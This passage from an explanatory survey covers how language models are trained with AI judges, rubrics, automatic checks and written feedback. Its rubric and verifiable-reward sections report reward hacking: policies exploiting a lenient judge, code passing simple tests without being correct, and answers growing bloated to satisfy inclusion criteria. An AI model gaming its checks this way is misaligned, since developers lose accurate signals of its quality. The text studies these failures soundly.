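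PaLM 2 needed little explanation of the task. When asked simply which summary was better, it made the same choice as people 76.1% of the time, and detailed rating instructions raised this only to 77.4%. It had evidently learned roughly what people want from a summary in its earlier training, though the smallest version of PaLM 2 reached only 62.7%. Developers who rely on a model's existing standard for good output need to know that it matches their own. Lee and colleagues checked this against human comparisons, which they also used to choose the wording of the prompt.

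Labels from a single model share that model's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that bias or overconfidence in an AI judge can distort what the policy learns. Several summaries from the policy trained on model labels ended with "How do I get over this?", although the posters hadn't asked this. The policy trained on human labels made errors too, such as inventing a poster's age. In a small check of 70 examples, people found no significant difference in quality.

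### Grading against a rubric

Lee and colleagues also used a model's mark from 1 to 10 directly as the reward, without comparisons or a reward model, and this worked at least as well. But a single mark doesn't show what the model is rewarding. A rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an output, makes this more explicit.

In work at Scale AI, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each medical or scientific question its own rubric. A language model usually wrote it, working from a reference answer, and produced between 7 and 20 criteria with weights. During training, another model decided which criteria an answer met. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight, the reward is

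$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In a second version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. This version did better, and Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weights can be brittle.

One of their questions shows why. It is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis, or too much acid in the blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the dose in the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Under the fixed weights, the rubric is worth 5.3 points. An answer that consists only of "about 150 over four hours" gets 1.9 points, for the right dose and for avoiding a listed mistake. An answer that applies the formula to the patient's data, includes a warning about correcting too quickly and then gives the dose as the full 780 gets 2.6 points,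 even though this is the kind of advice the reference answer cautions against.

Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. They tested it on 1,000 other prompts from the set, using criteria that physicians had written.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
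| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics were more useful when the model had a reference answer, so the writer of that answer had supplied part of the knowledge that a rater would otherwise need. Rubrics written without a reference answer did hardly better than a judge that was simply given one. The test, HealthBench, favours training on rubrics because it also grades by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the main evaluation. But training on rubrics also improved scores on a multiple-choice science test, where the model couldn't raise its score by appealing to a judge's preferences.

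### Faults that nobody listed

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways a rubric can fail. The judge may apply it wrongly, or the rubric may leave something out. They trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong model as the judge, then had three leading models check the results.

The weak judge often credited answers that met only half of a criterion or were roughly on the right topic, and policies learned to benefit from this. At the first check on medical questions, all three leading models rejected 39% of the criteria, by weight, that the weak judge had newly credited. By the end, they rejected 65%. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

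But using a better judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. The three leading models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On a seven-point scale, training had made the answers more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

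Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to being correct or leaving something out. A doctor can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead. Gunjal and colleagues had met the same difficulty. Removing the criteria for common mistakes didn't change their results, and they thought a model writing a rubric might not foresee the mistakes that matter.

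The best argument for keeping comparisons is that a rater who sees a bloated answer beside a clear one can object to the bloat even if her instructions don't mention it. A rubric writer has to anticipate the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work that updates rubrics during training by comparing pairs of outputs, which adds criteria the first draft missed.

The evidence against these rubrics comes from three model judges. On single criteria, they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but no humans confirmed their verdicts on whole answers. Each policy also comes from a single training run.

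### Answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer to a math problem against the known answer, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this check is a rubric with a single criterion.

The method has worked very well in mathematics and programming, and researchers have extended it to other subjects with definite answers. Gunjal and colleagues cite General-Reasoner, which trained on 200,000 questions from fields including physics and finance and reported a ten-point gain on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Unlike a human rater, a checking program isn't affected by flattery or time pressure. Whoever writes the problem, the answer or the tests must still know what is wanted, but needs to get it right only once per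 problem.

A summary of the beach post has no such answer. Two good summaries may share few words, so counting shared words, as ROUGE does, isn't a reliable way to check for a match. A program can count a summary's tokens, but a reader has to judge whether the summary conveys the post.

Open-ended requests often contain one part that a program can check. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Developers can use rules like the one about the letter g to produce comparisons without a rater. But "Go. Go. Go." also passes that check, so a policy rewarded only for the letters could learn to ignore the rest of the request.

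Even in mathematics and code, outputs can pass automatic checks without doing what was intended. In Wen and colleagues' study, training produced programs that passed two simple tests but were not correct more often. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, the solutions reached the right answer but became almost unreadable. A solution can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps that a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports that using checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

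Mahmoud and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved substantially even when the reward was spurious, so a higher test score after training with an automatic check doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the check.

### Feedback in words

People can also stay in the process but describe what is wrong with an output instead of ranking it. A comparison of two summaries carries at most one bit of information, while a sentence can say which fact is missing. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, turned such sentences into training data:

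1. InstructGPT summarised 100 Reddit posts, and the researchers wrote feedback on each summary.
2. The model used the feedback to write 20 new versions of each summary.
3. A program picked the version whose text was most similar in meaning to the feedback, since feedback often describes the ideal summary.
4. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen versions.

People preferred the resulting summaries to those by Reddit users 51.0% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. When GPT-3 instead learned from the uncorrected summaries, the figure was 44.0%. In a direct comparison, the model trained on corrected summaries won 57.0% of the time, again with a standard error of 5 points, so the benefit of the feedback could be due to chance. The corrected summaries themselves are better evidence, because they included at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15%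 when the model rewrote its summary without seeing the feedback.

Writing feedback requires more from people than ranking does, because they have to identify a fault and put it into words, whereas a rater can prefer one summary without knowing why. The model also has to be able to follow the feedback. In a test where models were told to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 did exactly as instructed in 38.5% of cases, and smaller versions did so in less than 10%.

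In 2022, the researchers who designed the method also wrote the feedback. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired people to write feedback on 5,000 summaries. The hired writers' wording varied more, and picking the version most similar to the feedback no longer beat picking at random. Asking a model which version had followed the feedback worked better, winning 56% of comparisons against random picks. Picking the longest version won 65%, another sign of how much people like longer summaries.

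The hired writers also wrote their own summaries, which people preferred to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time. People preferred the best system's summaries to the hired writers' about 50.8% of the time. That system generated 64 summaries with a model trained on written feedback and chose among them with a reward model trained on comparisons. Neither kind of feedback did as well alone, so comparisons were still useful in addition to written feedback.

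### Sending only the hard cases to people

If a model labels most pairs correctly, developers can save human effort for the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels, and then checked how strongly the reward model's scores supported each label. Strong support suggested an easy pair with a correct label. The team automatically reversed labels that the scores strongly contradicted, and had people label pairs from the doubtful range next to these. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels and GPT-4o's most trustworthy labels, and repeated the process.

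On the data published by Bai and colleagues, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when they labelled 7%. Policies trained with DPO on the final labels won more often against a common baseline than policies trained on all the human labels. The win rates were 58.1% and 55.7% on the Bai data, and 62.3% and 60.2% on the Reddit summaries.

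These savings are less certain than they look, because the study collected no new human labels. Xu and colleagues took the "human" answers from existing datasets that they had first corrected with another reward model. They trained that model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of the labels in the first dataset and 20% in the second. The reference answers therefore depended on a full set of human labels, and the correction had removed the ones that are hardest for a reward model to predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the win rates, so no one checked whether people preferred the results.

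The method also finds only the mistakes that look doubtful. If GPT-4o consistently preferred summaries that sound fluent but add a false detail, the reward model would learn that preference and score those summaries much higher, so the wrong labels would end up among the easy pairs. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the easy pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. They intend this check to catch major misunderstandings of the task, and it could easily miss a mistake that affects a few pairs in a hundred.

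Their instructions to GPT-4o for the Reddit summaries list the same six qualities that Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters. GPT-4o was applying a standard that people had worked out years earlier by ranking summaries and arguing about them.

### What developers use now

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets of human comparisons come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, which includes the data that Wang and colleagues used to compare marks with rankings.

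Developers still buy human comparisons. Lambert describes professional workforces that produce data for the most popular models, and calls a contract of about $500,000 small. Such a contract might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and developers discard more of the early data because they and the raters are still agreeing on what they want. Many newer teams avoid the expense by using AI feedback or someone else's reward model. Developers also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do, so some human effort has moved away from ranking answers.

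Companies sometimes disclose only part of how they train a model, as OpenAI did when it revealed that thumbs ratings were used in its GPT-4o update. Users whom an application asks to choose between two answers usually can't tell whether their choice will train a model or only help evaluate one.

A model trained on an AI judge's labels may also learn the preferences of raters who worked on an earlier model, so even a full count of the human comparisons used for the new model could understate their influence. In *Constitutional AI*, the model that rewrote the harmful replies had been trained on human comparisons to be helpful, and so had the model that labelled the pairs in the version with step-by-step reasoning.
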